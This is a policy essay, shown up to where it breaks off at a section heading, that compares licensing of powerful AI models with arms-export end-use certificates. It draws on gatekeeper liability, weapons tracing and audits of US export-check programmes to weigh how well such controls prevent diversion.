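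Curl and Rozenshtein describe a case in which a user relies on false medical information from an AI system and it is not obvious who is responsible. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the information. They suggest that developers and deployers should generally be responsible for unpredictable failures, and that responsibility should shift towards the user when the misuse is deliberate.

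The principle is weaker against deliberate misuse. Users can easily avoid such misuse, so they are plainly the least-cost avoiders. But making them liable helps only if the threat of punishment deters them, and somebody planning a biological attack may not care about a lawsuit or may be out of the law's reach.

### Kraakman's conditions

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions that Kraakman proposed for making gatekeepers liable:

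- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties don't deter it.
- Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else is on the market.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers does fairly well on these tests. Helping to build a weapon is serious enough, and the developer can refuse the request whichever deployer's product it comes through. A scandal would hurt the developer, but like a pharmacy it also loses a sale when it turns a customer away. AI companies are less natural gatekeepers in this respect, because gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent (Laidlaw, 2010, *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*). The third condition is the hardest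 to meet, because a refused customer may find an equally capable model elsewhere. A developer that has published its model's weights can't meet it at all.

A deployer often knows more about its customers than the developer does. A company that sells software to hospitals, for instance, can check that a buyer is a hospital. But there are far more deployers than developers, many are small, and a customer refused by one can try another. Deployers can be reliable gatekeepers only if nearly all of them run the checks, and supervising them all would be expensive.

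Individual users can't act as their own gatekeepers, so a user licence is useful only if somebody else checks it. A university or laboratory can act as a gatekeeper for its staff, because it already knows who they are and can decide which of them get access.

Dividing the checks between developer and deployer would suit what each can see. The developer could refuse the most dangerous requests for all its deployers, and the deployer could verify who the customer is. Because these checks would rely on different evidence, they would be less likely to fail together.

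Kraakman described several roles for a gatekeeper, which Zittrain summarises. A "bouncer" turns people away on simple grounds, such as a missing certificate. A "chaperone" has a continuing relationship with a client and can watch for subtler problems, and a "whistleblower" reports suspicions to the authorities. A cloud provider that checks a customer's name against a list acts as a bouncer. A deployer that monitors customers' use of its product for several months is closer to a chaperone. This monitoring costs more but might catch someone using a stolen identity.

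Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, who may find it harder to deal with a gatekeeper. Badly designed rules can even discourage gatekeepers from looking. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages online. In 1991 a court found for the online service CompuServe, which it believed could not screen material in advance. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because it did screen its message boards. The Prodigy court acknowledged that its ruling might lead the company to screen less. A 1996 statute overrode that ruling. If courts held AI deployers liable only for misuse they had noticed, deployers would have a similar reason to stop monitoring. A licence can avoid this by making monitoring compulsory.

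*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, objects more broadly that penalties for gatekeepers are worth having only if, combined with penalties for wrongdoers and their companies, they deter misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. That is hard to show, especially when a new duty is added to existing ones. This is a fair challenge to a chain of AI licences, since each extra licence has to be worth its cost given the others.

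### Detection and penalties

The arithmetic so far assumes each bad actor tries only once. If the three independent checks together let through 1 percent of attempts, somebody who applied under a new false identity each time would have nearly a 10 percent chance of getting through in ten attempts, and almost 40 percent in fifty. Refusal alone does little to stop people who can try again. If the gatekeeper also reports suspicious applicants and the police follow up, each new attempt carries a risk of being caught.

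Nagin, in *Deterrence*, refines the point that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment. He concludes from recent reviews of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters more than the punishment that follows. A 1 percent chance of a $10 million fine and a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine both cost an offender $100,000 on average, but Nagin's conclusion suggests that the more likely fine would deter more people. His evidence is about crime, however, and a large company that calculates its expected fines might treat the two alike.

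Online copying shows that extending the law may not be enough without more funding for enforcement. In 1997 the United States made it a crime to wilfully share copyrighted works online, even without seeking a profit. Zittrain writes that this alone could not bring copying back down to its level before the internet, because there was no matching investment in police and prosecutors. Publicity may make limited enforcement more effective. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that a well-publicised case's effect on other firms can matter more than its effect on the defendant.

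### Chips, pills, files and services

How much damage a single leak does depends on what is moving along the chain.

| | Chip | Pill | Model file | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes | Yes, until someone takes it | No, because nobody knows how many copies exist | The supplier can measure use |
| Does use destroy it? | No | Yes | No | No, but each use takes computing time |
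| Can the holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No, but the user can keep the answers |
| Can the supplier withdraw it after delivery? | Only by getting it back | Only by getting it back | No, once copies have spread | Yes, at once |

A diverted pill supplies one dose, and anyone who wants more has to get past the controls again, so regulators can sensibly measure a leak as the share of pills diverted. A diverted chip does more harm because it keeps working for years. But a few missing chips matter much less than the thousands that an advanced model needs, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that outsiders can detect the largest data centres, some from satellite images.

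If one copy of a model file leaks, anyone who wants it may eventually have it, whereas if 1 percent of a shipment of pills goes astray, the other 99 percent still reach the right people. Suppose that 100 licensed organisations each hold a copy of the file and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 63 percent. It is therefore safer to license fewer organisations to hold the file.

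Zittrain described a similar loss of control over music and film sharing. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Zittrain argued that the ruling had no practical effect on how people distributed or used such software, because the newest versions no longer needed a central service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to programmers and ask them to write software that could be recalled or changed after installation.

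The supplier of a remote service can check a customer at every use and end access if it finds that it made a mistake. It can't take back the answers it has already given, and it has to notice the misuse first. Still, someone who uses a stolen identity to access the service for a week does much less damage than someone who uses one to download the whole model.

Some researchers want to make chips a little more like services by adding components that would let regulators see when somebody is using them for a large training run. Curl and Rozenshtein say more research is needed on whether this is technically feasible, and warn that restrictions built into chips could push buyers towards less controlled products from other countries.

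## End-use certificates in the arms trade

Once rifles leave the country that made them, its officials can no longer seize them and can usually inspect them only if the buyer's government agrees. Exporting governments try to make up for this by asking for an end-use certificate before they grant a licence. AI licensing would face the same difficulty, because the licensing authority would need to bind people further down the supply chain whom it doesn't control.

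### One sale from licence to later use

Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?*, a 2008 study of end-use certificates, divides an arms sale to a foreign army into four stages: licensing, transit, delivery, and later use or resale.

The manufacturer applies to its own government for an export licence and attaches a certificate from the buyer's defence ministry. Licensing officials should then authenticate the certificate and verify it, two checks that *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Authentication means making sure the document is genuine, for instance by confirming the signature and stamp with the ministry. Verification means making sure its contents are true, which includes asking whether the army plausibly needs 5,000 rifles of the type ordered and whether it kept its promises last time.

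The countries that a shipment crosses may also have to authorise it. Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues report in *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (2026) that many of these countries rely on the same end-use papers and the export licence. A false certificate that deceives the licensing office can therefore get the shipment through later checks too. According to the Small Arms Survey, this is why traffickers concentrate on the licensing stage. Once they have a licence, they rarely have much trouble with customs.

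On delivery, the importing country's customs authority can issue a delivery verification certificate, which confirms that the weapons arrived but does not prevent anyone from diverting them later.

After weapons are delivered, the exporting government relies mainly on the buyer's promises. The buyer usually agrees to use the weapons only for the stated purpose and not to re-export them without the exporter's consent. Some exporters forbid re-export altogether, while others allow it to a list of friendly countries or ask only for notice. If the buyer breaks a promise, the exporter often has no legal remedy unless the sales contract includes the same terms. Its main sanction is to refuse future licences, which matters to a government that expects to buy again. Belgium and Germany had made such refusals official policy by 2008.

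A private buyer, such as a gun dealer, signs its own statement. The dealer's government may add an import certificate confirming that it knows about the sale and doesn't object, but the government makes no promise about what the dealer does with the weapons afterward.

### What a certificate should contain

Several groups of states have published guidelines, including the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Wassenaar Arrangement (a group of states that coordinate their export controls) and two African regional bodies. Together they represent more than 90 states, and Domit and colleagues found that they largely agree on the essentials:

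- the names and addresses of the exporter and the end user
- the country of final destination
- the type of goods, and their quantity or value
- what the buyer will use them for
- the name, position and signature of the end user's representative, and the date

Some guidelines add an expiry date, a contract number and a register number, which make it harder to use one certificate for several sales.

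Bromley and Griffiths (2010), in *End-User Certificates*, compared the EU, OSCE and Wassenaar guidelines. All three treated a promise about use as essential where appropriate but listed the no-re-export clause as optional, so a buyer could have satisfied the guidelines in full without promising to keep the weapons. Only the Wassenaar list mentioned letting the exporting state's officials visit the goods.

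A senior official of the importing state should sign the certificate, though governments don't always follow this rule. Most exporting states accept whatever form the importing state uses, but Sweden prints its own certificate on banknote paper. The exporter's customer has to complete it, and the Swedish embassy in the customer's country forwards a signed copy to the Swedish licensing authority. This makes forgery much harder, but it doesn't stop a genuine official from signing a false statement.

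### Exporters' rules on paper

The Small Arms Survey compared the laws, regulations and administrative practices of the ten largest exporters of small arms (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Austria, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan). All ten asked for the end user and the end use, and eight restricted re-export either always or in some cases. Belgium and Italy demanded proof of delivery for every export, and five others could ask for it. But only the United Kingdom and the United States reported any monitoring after delivery, and the United Kingdom did so very selectively.

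The study could not establish how officials used these powers. The rules left them much discretion, such as whether to require a no-re-export clause, and with rare exceptions the governments published nothing about how they decided. It was also unclear whether exporting states systematically checked certificates, even though a phone call to the supposed issuer would expose many false ones.

The gap between rules and practice remains. Giezendanner and colleagues analysed the reports that governments file under the Arms Trade Treaty and a United Nations programme on small arms, and counted 135 states that require a licence or other written permission to move small arms across their borders. Sixty-six states reported assessing the risks of an export, and 42 reported measures to prevent unauthorised re-export.

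| Measure | States that report it |
|---|---|
| Licence or written permission for transfers | 135 |
| Risk assessment before export | 66 |
| Measures against unauthorised re-export | 42 |

These figures depend on what governments chose to report. A state may have a rule and not report it, or report a rule that nobody applies. Several of the states without a risk assessment also don't export arms. Still, far fewer governments report controls on the last stage of a sale than on the first.

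Governments also disclose little about diversion. Of 153 states that reported to the UN programme between 2014 and 2024, 47 collected information on diversion connected with international transfers, and only four gave details. Some don't gather the information systematically, and others consider it too sensitive to publish. So an official deciding on a licence may never learn that the buyer broke a promise to another country.

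### Forged, sold and incomplete certificates

The studies classify misuse in different ways, but the most useful way for a licensing scheme is to sort cases by the check that would catch them.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | The named government never issued the document | Asking that government |
| Sold signature | A corrupt official signs, but won't defend the document | Asking that government |
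| Sold signature with backing | A corrupt official signs and vouches for it to anyone who asks | Noticing that the order makes no sense, or asking someone independent |
| Missing details | The document leaves out the exporter, the exact user or a reference number | Refusing a licence until the buyer supplies them |
| Broken promise | The buyer receives the weapons and passes them on | Inspection after delivery, or tracing |

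The Small Arms Survey reports that officials who agree to vouch for a false certificate are much rarer than those who only sign one, and that they charge far more. So a simple check is worth making even though a determined buyer can get around it.

UNIDIR's *Examining Options to Enhance Common Understanding and Strengthen End Use* (2015), from the UN's disarmament research institute, collected cases from the experts who monitor UN arms embargoes. In one, a Polish official approved an arms export based on an end-use certificate from the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen, which had merged into another state two years earlier. The weapons went to Croatia, which was under embargo. The official later told investigators that the documents had raised no doubts. At the time, Poland didn't check foreign documents through its embassies.

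In another of these cases, authenticating the certificate would not have been enough. In 1999 Ukraine exported 68 tons of arms and ammunition on a certificate from Burkina Faso, and the shipment went on to Liberia and then, the experts believed, to rebels in Sierra Leone. Ukraine said the seals were authentic. But the order was for Warsaw Pact ammunition and Burkina Faso's army used NATO-standard weapons, so an official who knew what the army used would have had reason to doubt even a genuine certificate.

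Exporters sometimes lack a reliable list of who may sign end-use certificates. In 2013 a UN committee asked Libya to name its authorised signatories, and Libya named two. Experts later obtained documents with other officials' signatures, which people had used to try to buy more than 42 million rounds of ammunition and 65,000 assault rifles.

These cases come from embargoed conflicts, where buyers have the strongest reason to cheat and UN experts are investigating. They are good evidence of how certificates fail but don't show how often. The same caution applies to 75 certificates and similar documents that Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons from war zones, examined in 2019. Domit and colleagues report that only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and 14 gave its full address. Nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number. Two documents issued by the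 same authority five years apart had the same number, probably because of poor record-keeping.

All 75 certificates related to weapons that were later diverted. Without a matching sample from sales without diversion, nobody can tell whether incomplete certificates make diversion more likely or whether most certificates are incomplete. A comparison would take fairly little work, since governments already hold the files, and licensing officials would learn from it which omissions deserve their attention.

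Bromley and Griffiths show that weak paperwork also occurs in rich, stable states. In 2005 dealers used British import licences to get permission to ship more than 100,000 assault rifles, along with other weapons, from Bosnia to the United Kingdom. At least 78,000 rifles arrived, but at least one shipment went to Iraqi government forces instead. A Swiss import certificate issued around the same time covered 30,000 assault rifles, of which 4,272 went to Switzerland. Most of the other weapons exported under it also went to Iraqi government forces. Swiss law required the importer to prove that the goods had arrived, or to report that it hadn't used the certificate in full. The authorities received notice of cancellation only after the shipments to Iraq and the legal deadline. The broker denied any part in the shipments and said someone else had used the documents.

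Governments have discussed common standards since the late 1990s. By September 2009, 47 of the 56 OSCE states had exchanged sample certificates, which help officials recognise forgeries. A 2015 UNIDIR survey of governments worldwide found a significant group willing to share templates, but not all of them were ready to help one another check documents. In 2025, Domit and colleagues were still proposing a shared list of the officials entitled to sign certificates. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of developments in 2025, found that states increasingly act unilaterally on export controls, so progress may not get easier.

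### Promises not to re-export

A buyer can sign an end-use certificate in good faith and still disagree with the exporter about what it promised. In 2003 Switzerland sold more than 225,000 hand grenades to a Middle Eastern government that had signed a declaration not to re-export them. The next year that government donated some of them to another country in the region for counter-terrorism. The second country then lost them, and in 2021 investigators found a Swiss grenade of the same type in Syria. Switzerland considered the donation a breach, but the declaration hadn't defined "re-export" or distinguished it from a gift or a loan. In 2012 Switzerland reworded the declaration to cover transfers without payment, and the next year it began systematic visits to buyers.

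Vague wording is common. Nearly all of the 75 documents contained a no-re-export clause, but it was worded in 19 different ways. A buyer with weapons from several countries might be bound by several different promises.

Clear wording doesn't stop a government that decides to ignore it. In 2015, Czechia sold seven military helicopters to the United Arab Emirates under a licence that barred their transfer. UN experts later found the helicopters' serial numbers in a purchase contract of the Libyan National Army, one of the forces in Libya, which was under an arms embargo.

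### Tracing weapons back to their last lawful owner

Tracing starts with weapons that have been captured or seized. Conflict Armament Research sends small teams to work beside the local forces that took them. The teams photograph serial numbers, factory marks and packaging, and the group then asks the manufacturer or its government who bought the weapon. It asks each successive buyer the same question until it reaches the last lawful owner. An import mark shortens the search because it shows which state received the weapon.

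Tracing often fails because the weapon is so old that its records are gone, it lacks usable marks, or a government doesn't answer. The Council of the European Union's *Project in support of a global reporting mechanism on illicit conventional arms* (2026), which sets out continued EU funding for this work, confirms that replies are voluntary. By then the group's database held more than a million weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items. Its teams had found some unauthorised transfers within two months of a weapon leaving the factory.

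Conflict Armament Research's *Typology of Diversion* (2018) gives the most detailed breakdown. The group had recorded 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 conflict-affected countries and identified the point of diversion in 1,072 of them.

| How the weapons left lawful hands | Cases | Share of 1,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured in battle | 321 | 30% |
| Lost from a state's custody, cause unknown | 291 | 27% |
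| Supplied or passed on by a state | 236 | 22% |
| Leaked from poorly guarded stores | 124 | 12% |
| Lost when a state collapsed | 57 | 5% |
| Unclear | 43 | 4% |

In 42 cases, about 4 percent of the 1,072, a government had apparently passed weapons on in breach of an end-use certificate. Eleven governments were involved, and six countries had made the original, legal exports. In another 150 cases a state passed on imported weapons, but the group didn't know whether a certificate existed, mostly because the manufacturer hadn't replied. If all of those transfers also breached a certificate, the share would be 18 percent.

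Even at the higher figure, most of the traced cases had causes that no promise could prevent, such as an army losing its rifles in battle. In 113 cases of loss from custody, the country where the weapon turned up had also issued the certificate, so the buyer had probably kept the weapon until somebody captured or stole it. For these cases, the useful questions at the licensing stage would have been how well the buyer guarded its stores and whether it was likely to lose a war.

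However, counting cases may understate how much states pass on, because one government decision can move a great deal at once. States' 236 cases accounted for 58 percent of all the ammunition in the sample. Such transfers can also be fast. Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the United States on 12 December 2015 on a certificate naming the United States as the end user. Investigators documented its launch tube in Ramadi, Iraq, 68 days later. They concluded that the United States and Saudi Arabia, among others, had supplied imported weapons, apparently to Syrian opposition forces, without the original exporters' permission. Islamic State had then captured or otherwise obtained some of them.

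Tracing weapons doesn't show what share of certified exports is diverted. Investigators see only weapons that reached a war zone, and only where local authorities let them in and the roads are safe enough. They don't see the weapons that stayed with the approved buyer. Suppose they trace 1,000 stray rifles to sales under certificates. The system would be failing badly if exporters had sold 10,000 rifles that way, but it might be working well if they had sold 10 million.

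Nobody has a good figure for the total illicit trade in small arms. Estimates from around 2000 put it at between 10 and 50 percent of the value of the whole trade, but Giezendanner and colleagues point out that the value of the legal trade is unknown. Tracing is good at correcting a licensing authority's beliefs about particular buyers, and it can do so within months.

### A certificate for AI use

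An AI company or its government could ask for a similar certificate before giving a customer a powerful model. The customer could state who will use the model and for what purpose, and promise to keep its safeguards in place, report any theft, and let the supplier review the customer's records. At least for a model on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can see what customers ask, so a promise about purpose would be easier to check than in the arms trade, where manufacturers can't see how their weapons are used.

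A certificate that identified only the user would miss cases where the same user diverts the goods to another use. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* gives the example of an army that receives weapons only for training and then uses them in security operations. Similarly, a laboratory given access to an AI model's sensitive virology answers for vaccine work could use them for another project without passing anything on.

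What counts as re-export depends on what the customer received.

| What the customer has | What would correspond to re-export | How the supplier might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a remote service | Sharing or reselling the login, or building a product that passes on unrestricted access | Unusual patterns of use |
| A copy of the model file | Sending on the file or a modified version, or letting outsiders use it on the holder's computers | Probably only if a copy surfaces |
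| Chips | Selling them, or renting out their use from a distance | Inspection or tracing |
| An open-weight model | Nothing, since anyone may already download it | Not applicable |

A certificate would have to explicitly cover these cases, such as lending a login to a subcontractor. Otherwise a customer could argue, as the grenade buyer might have, that it never sold anything. The model's answers are harder to control. A customer can forward a sensitive explanation or use thousands of answers to train another model. A contract could forbid both, but nobody could trace the explanation once it had left the customer's computers.

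Tracing a leaked model would also be harder than tracing a rifle. Weapons usually carry a serial number, but copies of a model file are identical, so a leaked copy wouldn't show which customer it came from. A developer could put a different hidden mark in each copy, but further training might erase it.

Suppliers of remote services can rely partly on technical control instead of customers' promises, and some makers of physical goods have tried to do the same. In 2017 investigators documented commercial drones that Islamic State had modified to drop explosives in Iraq. According to *A Case For Tracing*, by Conflict Armament Research, the manufacturer had electronically blocked its drones from operating in Iraq and Syria before that organisation contacted it. The manufacturer did not share precise sales or export records, so its control over the drones did little to help explain how they reached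 Iraq.

Most AI customers are private firms, so their certificates would resemble a gun dealer's statement more than a defence ministry's. Bromley and Griffiths found that international guidelines had little to say about private firms' statements, which were involved in both the British and the Swiss cases. The threat of losing future licences is also weaker for a small firm, which can close and apply again under another name. Certificates would probably work best for a limited number of large customers, such as ministries, universities and established companies, that expect to keep buying and whose signatures somebody can confirm by phone.

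## Inspections and audits of exported goods

To learn whether a buyer is keeping the promises in its signed certificate, an exporting government has to send officials to inspect the goods. The United States is one of the few large arms exporters known to do this after delivery, and its auditors publish detailed criticism of the inspections, so most of the evidence is American.

### Three kinds of check

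Officials can check a buyer at three points. In a pre-licence check, they visit the buyer while the application is pending to find out whether the firm exists, ordered the goods and has a plausible use for them. If the buyer fails, the government can refuse the licence. Officials make a pre-shipment check after granting the licence but before the goods leave, when they can still stop the delivery. In a post-shipment check, an inspector asks to see the delivered goods. This is too late to prevent the sale, but the result can affect the buyer's next application or start an investigation.

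Three US departments run programmes to check exported goods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed parts of all three programmes.

| Department | What it covers | When it checks | Who makes most checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State (the Blue Lantern programme) | Weapons that American companies sell abroad | Before the licence, before shipment, after shipment | Embassy staff |
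| Commerce | Dual-use items and, since 2020, most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns | Before the licence, after shipment | Export control officers posted abroad |
| Defense (the Golden Sentry programme) | Weapons that the US government itself supplies to other governments | After delivery | Military cooperation staff at embassies |

An inspector at Commerce recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach, such as goods in the wrong place. "Unverified" means the inspector couldn't complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the buyer.

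### Blue Lantern in fiscal 2025

The State Department closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025 and judged 27 percent of them unfavourable, according to its annual report, as summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reported that the share was more than a third the year before.

The most common reason for an unfavourable result was that somebody refused to cooperate, which happened in 55 cases, up from 32. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about a foreign party or thought the party was unreliable. In 20 they couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, in nine they couldn't confirm that a foreign party existed, and in five the storage wasn't secure. These add up to 118, more than the roughly 95 unfavourable cases, so some cases probably had more than one reason.

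| Region | Share of checks begun in 2025 | Unfavourable, 2024 | Unfavourable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37% | 41.4% | 22% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 36.2% | 23% |
| Western Hemisphere | 10% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 5% | 55.3% | 33% |
| South and Central Asia | 4% | 16.7% | 50% |

The rates swing widely partly because they are based on few checks. The department began a little over 390 checks in the year, so only about 16 were in South and Central Asia, where a few bad results could change the rate a lot.

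### Why 27 percent is not a diversion rate

The State Department looks for signs of trouble when it chooses Blue Lantern cases, so the Blue Lantern figure does not mean that buyers divert a quarter of American weapons exports. The department compares the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities and uses the matches to flag cases for a possible check. In fiscal 2025 staff reviewed 173,514 matches, more than 400 for every check they began.

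Suppose a government grants 40,000 licences, checks the 400 that look riskiest and finds problems with 108 of them, or 27 percent. If 1 percent of the other 39,600 also have problems, that adds 396. The rate across all licences is then about 1.3 percent, far below the 27 percent among those checked.

An unfavourable result can occur without diversion. A buyer who turns inspectors away might be hiding something or might just resent a visit from foreign officials, and when a check takes place before shipment, the buyer has no goods to divert yet. Checks can also miss diversion, since a buyer who passes one can resell the goods a week later.

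Checks on firearms show how much the share rated favourable depends on whom officials check and when. In March 2020, responsibility for controlling exports of most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that State rated 73 percent of its 376 firearms checks favourable in the three fiscal years before the move, while Commerce rated 92 percent of its 310 checks favourable in three years after it.

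The buyers probably hadn't become that much more honest. Exports of these guns to resellers in countries with a high risk of diversion rose substantially over the period. State had mostly checked buyers before granting a licence, while most of Commerce's checks came after shipment. State had also concentrated more on Africa, where 40 percent of its results were unfavourable, and its figures included fully automatic weapons. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between the two departments' results.

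To estimate how often exported goods are diverted, a government could check a random sample as well as the cases it considers risky. If 300 random checks found no diversion, officials could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent, provided that inspectors would have recognised any diversion.

### The chance of a visit

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on dual-use items and carries out the department's checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before a licensing decision, fewer than one for every 500 applications the bureau handles in a year. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, too late to stop the export.

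Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620, compared with more than 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) put the number of officers abroad in 2025 at 11, which would mean about 150 checks each. Madhani and Boak (2024), in *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia*, reported on a Senate investigation that also counted 11 officers and concluded that the bureau relied too much on chip makers to comply voluntarily.

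The number of enforcement officials stationed overseas has since grown to 25, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony in July by the head of the bureau. Kessler asked Congress to pay for 65 and said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

If officials check 1 percent of shipments, chosen at random, a buyer who diverts ten shipments has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of facing at least one check. The buyer would have to divert 69 shipments before a check became more likely than not.

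The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, found that officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. The actual rate is far lower. The audit counted 642 post-shipment checks against about 9.35 million exports between fiscal 2020 and 2024, which is 0.007 percent, or one in about 14,600.

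| Chance of a check on each diverted shipment | At least one check in 10 shipments | At least one check in 100 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007% (the China and Hong Kong average) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Comparing the checks with all exports is somewhat unfair. The bureau objected to a similar comparison in another audit, pointing out that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, pose little risk to national security. If only one in a hundred exports to China deserved attention, the 642 checks would cover about 0.7 percent of those exports, close to the rate in the simple example.

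The value of a small inspection force depends mostly on how it chooses its targets. Checking a random 1 percent of all exports to China and Hong Kong would be impractical, since it would have taken nearly 18,000 visits in fiscal 2024, about ten times as many as the bureau made worldwide the next year. If officials could instead identify risky shipments well enough to check a fifth of those that buyers divert, a buyer who diverted ten would very likely get at least one visit.

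### How Commerce chooses shipments

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, examined that choice for checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The United States had imposed strict controls on both countries in February 2022, so staff mainly looked for goods that might be reaching Russia and Belarus through other countries.

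Eight employees, called export compliance specialists, selected the shipments. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and kept track with spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". The bureau had written priorities for them, but most of the specialists didn't know about them or didn't use them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Some checked whether the parties had broken the rules before, while others didn't mention doing so consistently. None formally assessed which shipments in their region were riskiest.

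They also kept no record of why they chose a shipment to check, so nobody can go back and see which warning signs led to bad results, and this makes it hard to improve. The bureau's case system lacked supporting papers for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed. When asked, specialists could produce documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the inspector's report on the visit.

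The inspector general had found many of the same problems in 2020. The bureau agreed then to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data.

This time the bureau accepted four of the six recommendations. It refused to commission a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools, and the auditors were satisfied with that explanation. They disagreed over the other recommendation, that the bureau work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. The bureau replied that the number depends on changing priorities and on where officers can get access, and that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. The auditors answered that the bureau already sets targets for checks in its annual plan.

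Inspectors with a quota may pick easy visits, but without an estimate of how many checks are enough, neither Congress nor the bureau can tell whether 65 officials abroad would be too many or too few.

### After an unfavourable result

When a check is unfavourable, the specialist is required to put the parties on an internal watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of later applications, and to open a lead for investigators. When a check is unverified, the specialist is also required to put the parties on the watch list, and may nominate a party for the public Unverified List of foreign parties whose legitimacy the government couldn't confirm.

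The bureau often failed to take these steps. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. Specialists promptly added the parties from only 26 of the 94 unverified checks to the watch list. They took more than a year in 23 cases and never added the parties in 15. They added 19 parties only after the auditors asked. One Hong Kong company didn't answer the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

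The bureau defended its results by citing the almost 20 percent of checks that were unfavourable or unverified as proof that the checks worked, but only 5.6 percent were unfavourable. Failing to find a buyer is still useful information for a government deciding whether to approve another sale, especially if someone adds the buyer's name to the list.

The China audit found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the bureau's system months or years after approval. Nobody had made the visit for 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 had passed the deadline for closing the case, which is five or ten days after the specialist receives the officer's results, and half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. Specialists had not opened leads in five cases, and in 13 they had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. Management learned about these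 problems from the auditors, partly because the system can't alert anyone to an overdue check.

The bureau agreed to both recommendations in the China audit, which were about supervising the checks more closely. But it rejected the wording of the main finding, that it hadn't taken adequate action to enforce controls on China and Hong Kong. It argued that the auditors had looked at only one part of its enforcement, and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General agreed that it had looked at only one part, but replied that these checks are the bureau's main way of verifying that buyers haven't diverted goods. A study of one tool can't support such a broad conclusion about enforcement, but the specific failures are not in dispute.

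The odds calculated earlier fall further when specialists fail to follow up. If officials check 1 percent of shipments, inspectors recognise diversion half the time, and specialists open a lead in 31 of 38 cases, as they did for Russia and Belarus, a buyer who diverts ten shipments has only about a 4 percent chance of facing an investigation. An investigation may also take years to have any effect, because the bureau generally needs four or five years to investigate and close a case.

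### When trade promoters inspect their own contacts

In October 2024 the bureau had no officers covering most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere. GAO found that no officer covered 26 of the 36 countries that the government then considered high-risk for gun exports. In 2023 an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun that had been legally exported to Peru. In 2024 Commerce began denying licences by default for private buyers in the 36 countries, but it repealed that policy in September 2025, so the checks there now matter more.

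When no officer is available, the bureau can send special agents from the United States. They know the law and how to investigate, but they are less familiar with the country. Their trips last about two weeks and take weeks to plan, so they rarely make pre-licence checks, which the bureau's guidance says should take 14 days.

The remaining option is to ask diplomats, including the Commerce Department's own trade promotion staff, to carry out checks as a favour. Trade staff made 14 of the firearms checks in fiscal 2021 to 2023, about 5 percent of the total, and most of the 14 were pre-licence checks. In six countries, trade staff made every check.

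The officers' main job is to help American companies sell abroad. In 11 of the 14 checks, the officer was also responsible for recruiting local businesses to attend the SHOT Show, a large American gun trade fair. Twice, the officer registered the buyers as delegates to the show while completing the checks on them. Locally hired embassy staff also made at least two checks alone, which the bureau's rules forbid except in extraordinary circumstances.

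An officer whose performance is judged partly on exports has a reason to be lenient, though GAO did not show that any of these officers approved a bad buyer, and 14 checks are too few to compare their results with other inspectors'. Commerce agreed to write rules for such conflicts but denied that it is also a problem when export control officers help with trade promotion. An AI company would have the same conflict if the sales team that wanted a contract also decided whether the customer was safe.

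### Suspected violations by governments

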